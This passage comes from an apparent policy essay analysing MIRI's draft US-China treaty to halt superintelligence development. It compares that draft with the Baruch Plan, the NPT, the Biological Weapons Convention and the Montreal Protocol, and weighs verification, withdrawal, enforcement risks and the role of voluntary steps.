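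An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would run the agreement. Both would have to consent to any decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the computing limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The two countries would track chips, interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

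The draft has a serious gap here, because every such inspection needs the council's consent. The US and China would be the council's two members, and each could block inspections on its own territory, so the inspectors would have the least power over the two countries that matter most. Each country could still watch the other with its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious.

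Countries that did not join the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country, member or not, worked towards superintelligence, members would first respond with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The country taking action would publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

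The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues propose lifting its restrictions only once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods that work. They think this could take decades.

### Four earlier attempts at control

A treaty creates a legal duty, but states have broken legal duties before. Four earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies differed in how easily outsiders could spot cheating, how much a cheat stood to gain, and what anyone could do about it:

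| | What outsiders could verify | What a cheat could gain | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | Potentially a lot, since an international authority would have run the dangerous plants | An atomic bomb when almost nobody else had one | UN penalties that no country could veto |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Nuclear material at declared sites, but secret sites much less well | A deterrent against stronger enemies | Sanctions, and sometimes sabotage or airstrikes by other states |
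| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Almost nothing, since it has no inspectors | A weapon that rivals had given up | A complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto |
| Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989 | Reported production, and gases in the atmosphere | Cheaper foam and refrigerants | Trade bans, and the possible loss of aid |

The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for a world authority over atomic energy, never took effect, so it is evidence about whether rivals will sign an agreement rather than whether they will keep it. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the plan relied less on inspection than on ownership, since the authority would hold the facilities and materials needed for a bomb. MAGIC would apply much the same idea to AI. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added penalties for violators and insisted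 that no country could use its UN veto to escape them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported the Soviet delegate's objection that removing the veto violated the UN Charter. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) uses Soviet documents to show that Stalin publicly accepted the need for strict international control. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for the Soviet side, later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building one.

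The terms were also lopsided. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors in return for what *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls "a pinky promise" that the US would eventually disarm. But better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge its failure "overdetermined", since the two sides had conflicting interests around the world and increasingly mistrusted each other. By mid-1946 the American government itself had given up hope.

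The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a more modest aim. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, at least for the time being, and the other members promised not to build any and to let the IAEA check. The agency now monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine countries have it today, including four beyond the treaty's original five. Three of those four, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty.

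The fourth is North Korea. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm. Inspectors also missed a secret Iraqi programme, which was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then developed stronger rules for finding undeclared material. The NPT's record is good but imperfect, and most of its members had little wish for a bomb anyway.

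The Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

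President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the main Soviet biological weapons organisation, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the programme was over. The US really had given up its weapons but had no way to prove it, so its restraint did little to reassure the Soviet Union.

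The Montreal Protocol worked best. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member eventually joined. Members restricted trade with non-members, and richer countries paid much of the cost for poorer ones. The chemical companies also had substitutes to sell. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced about half the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

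### Which of these would an AI treaty resemble?

Large training runs look like the nuclear case because they need big buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that only a few companies can make. Better algorithms look more like the biological case because a small team can work on them in an ordinary office. Cheating on an AI agreement may also bring larger gains than in any of the four cases. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious plateau.

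The ozone agreement is the case least like AI, although Team Human cites it as a model. Breaking it could not have given a country control of the world, as transformative AI might. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, but AI developers have no safe substitute for customers who want the most capable model available. If researchers found a safe way to build equally capable AI, countries would have much less reason to cheat.

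The CFC-11 and Soviet cases also show that whether cheating can be stopped depends partly on who is doing it. In the CFC-11 case, businesses broke the rules and their government had little to gain by protecting them, so outside evidence was enough to get them stopped. In the Soviet case, the government itself was cheating. A Chinese or American start-up that secretly exceeded a training limit would resemble the CFC-11 factories, while a secret military project would resemble the Soviet laboratories, because the only people with legal authority to stop it would be those who had ordered it.

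Governments would also have to discover a violation early enough to stop it. The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material before a country could turn it into a bomb. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's upper limit in about 12 days. A suspected country would have five days to explain itself, and inspectors would get access a day after the council agreed. Inspectors could therefore get access in time only if somebody noticed the run within about its first five days and the council agreed immediately. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments could find a cluster that small. But one run just over the limit would not produce superintelligence, so governments might get several chances to catch a country that kept cheating.

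### Slow diplomats and fast algorithms

Critics doubt that diplomats could finish a treaty before it was out of date. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the nuclear arms treaty START I. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

Negotiations can go much faster when leaders badly want an agreement. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks, though their governments had been discussing one for years. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly found that proposals which would normally seem naive can become official policy in the right circumstances. This is the best argument for drafting a treaty now, even if nobody will sign it yet. But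 those circumstances may arise only after a disaster, and an AI disaster could leave no time to negotiate.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the US and China would first issue a joint declaration, then open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, then test verification methods, and only then adopt the full agreement. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 belongs roughly to the second step.

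Delay would also make a treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Someone with sixteen H100s could train it in about a week without anybody's permission. If a treaty limited only hardware, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues don't want.

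They therefore propose to restrict research as well, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. They think it might be feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical. Governments could keep track of that many people, though not of the roughly 70,000 who attend the top AI conferences.

This part of the plan is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used them. By May 2026, Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's code. A data centre that trained nothing could now be using an approved model to invent better training methods. Scher and colleagues wrote that AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on the use of models too,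 and that these would be more invasive.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a looser agreement that limits computing power but not research. He accepts that AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms. Anyone who wants a complete halt will see this as a fatal flaw, but it may be tolerable to people who want pacing, because progress would be slower and governments could raise the limit as safety research advanced.

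### Cheating, withdrawal and war

A country that finds a treaty inconvenient can also leave it openly. MIRI's draft would let a country withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but the country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. No country could easily make the US or China meet these conditions. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an agreement, and that their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations.

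Finke recommends letting members leave on only four months' notice, which would make joining less risky. He is concerned that a country outside the agreement could suddenly obtain enough chips to catch up. Since the fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months, members might need to leave that quickly to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want a long notice period so that the remaining members have time to deal with the one that is leaving.

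A stronger option is to give each country some physical control over the other's chips. American and Chinese officials could install off switches in each other's data centres, or design chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either way, a country that left the agreement could lose the use of its chips at once. Each government would need to be very confident that the other would not use the switches for blackmail, and few governments would accept that risk today.

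A treaty can be useful even if it doesn't last. The US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles, with no end date. The US withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had cheated. By then the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and the treaty had outlawed a race in those weapons for more than 30 years. Thirty years would be plenty of time for much of the safety work that AI researchers want to do. A treaty that everyone expects to end on a fixed date is less useful because, as Finke points out, developers could spend the time preparing for a burst of development afterwards.

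Enforcing the agreement could start a war. As precedents for Protective Actions, Scher and colleagues cite the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Unlike Iran and Iraq, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre in either country would be far more dangerous, even if the treaty barred retaliation.

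They reply that explicit rules make an attack less likely, because each side knows in advance what would provoke one. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could also lead to war. If a government thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might strike first even with no treaty in place. MIRI's draft could lower that fear by keeping both countries away from superintelligence. But a false accusation under the treaty could give a government a legal excuse to attack, and intelligence agencies have been badly wrong about secret weapons before.

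### Lost benefits and entrenched power

A long halt would also delay any benefits of advanced AI. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year and that a treaty delayed it by ten years, so that ten million people died who would otherwise have lived. With about eight billion people alive, the treaty would still save more lives than the delay lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Anyone who thinks the danger is anywhere near 10% should readily support the treaty if the delay really reduces that danger, but not if they think the treaty would collapse and restart the race with more chips in circulation. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny should also oppose it.

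Deciding who holds power during the halt may be harder. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would have a veto over the most advanced AI everywhere, and other countries would join the council only if both agreed. Within each country, officials would track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. A halt is probably the lesser danger if it ends, but a council that can postpone the end indefinitely would have a reason to do so, especially if its members liked the balance of power.

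If both countries stopped at once, the US would also keep whatever lead it had. A rival is unlikely to think a plan fair if it locks in another country's advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers draw this lesson from the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein agree that China will not accept permanent second place, and argue that the US should be ready to threaten trade restrictions.

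Such pressure might get China to negotiate, but a country that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat. China would have a better reason to comply with a limit that let it catch up to the American level before both countries stopped, but the US government would find that very hard to accept.

### From trusting companies to trusting governments

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs warning signs that both countries recognise and brakes that somebody can enforce, but not trust between them. Arms control usually works this way, with inspectors checking compliance because the countries don't trust each other.

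A treaty can greatly reduce the need to trust companies. A chief executive's good intentions matter less if inspectors count the chips and the police can close the data centre. Good intentions still matter for anything inspectors cannot see, such as whether a researcher reports a dangerous discovery. The public in each country would also have to trust its own government more, because officials would decide how strictly to apply the treaty's limits, perhaps to companies that the armed forces rely on.

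A binding agreement would still require some trust between governments. An American president would have to believe that China had declared nearly all its chips, and that Chinese officials would not use inspections to steal American methods. At present each country sees the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Governments have some advantages over companies as partners. They have spies to check each other's claims, they can punish cheats with tariffs as well as bad publicity, and they have no shareholders who could sue them for waiting. But they also have armies that want better AI, and no regulator can fine them as it could a company.

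AI might eventually make treaties easier to trust. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and let countries bind themselves. For instance, an AI inspector could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. But both sides would first have to agree that the inspector was honest, which is close to the alignment problem that the treaty is supposed to give researchers time to solve.

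### Do voluntary steps lead to a treaty?

Partial measures have sometimes helped bring about stronger ones. Nixon gave up US biological weapons before an international convention banned them, which made it easier for his diplomats to ask other countries to do the same. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, notes that the SALT agreements of the 1970s did not fully succeed in reducing nuclear arsenals but led to later treaties that went further.

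Weaker agreements can also become a substitute for stronger ones. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments created the much weaker IAEA in 1957 and did not return to the idea of international ownership. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments said these would last until regulation covered the same issues, but three years later Congress had not passed such a law. A government that dislikes regulation can point to a voluntary accord as proof that it has dealt with the problem.

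Many AI workers seem to want voluntary steps to lead to stronger measures. Fortune reported in July that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A company that sincerely wants to slow down has good reason to ask for this, but a company happy with the current pace can also ask for it publicly, knowing that a treaty is unlikely.

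A voluntary step helps later negotiators more if it produces information or tools they can use. Embedded evaluators learn what records a developer keeps and which of them are hard to fake. A shared measure of capability would give diplomats a number to negotiate over, and a chip maker that records every sale would make it easier to compile an inventory of chips later. A general promise to develop AI responsibly provides none of these. The most important step still missing is a joint American and Chinese test of ways to check what a data centre's chips are doing, which Scher and colleagues put in their third stage. The two governments could run this test in one data centre in each country without first agreeing on any limit.
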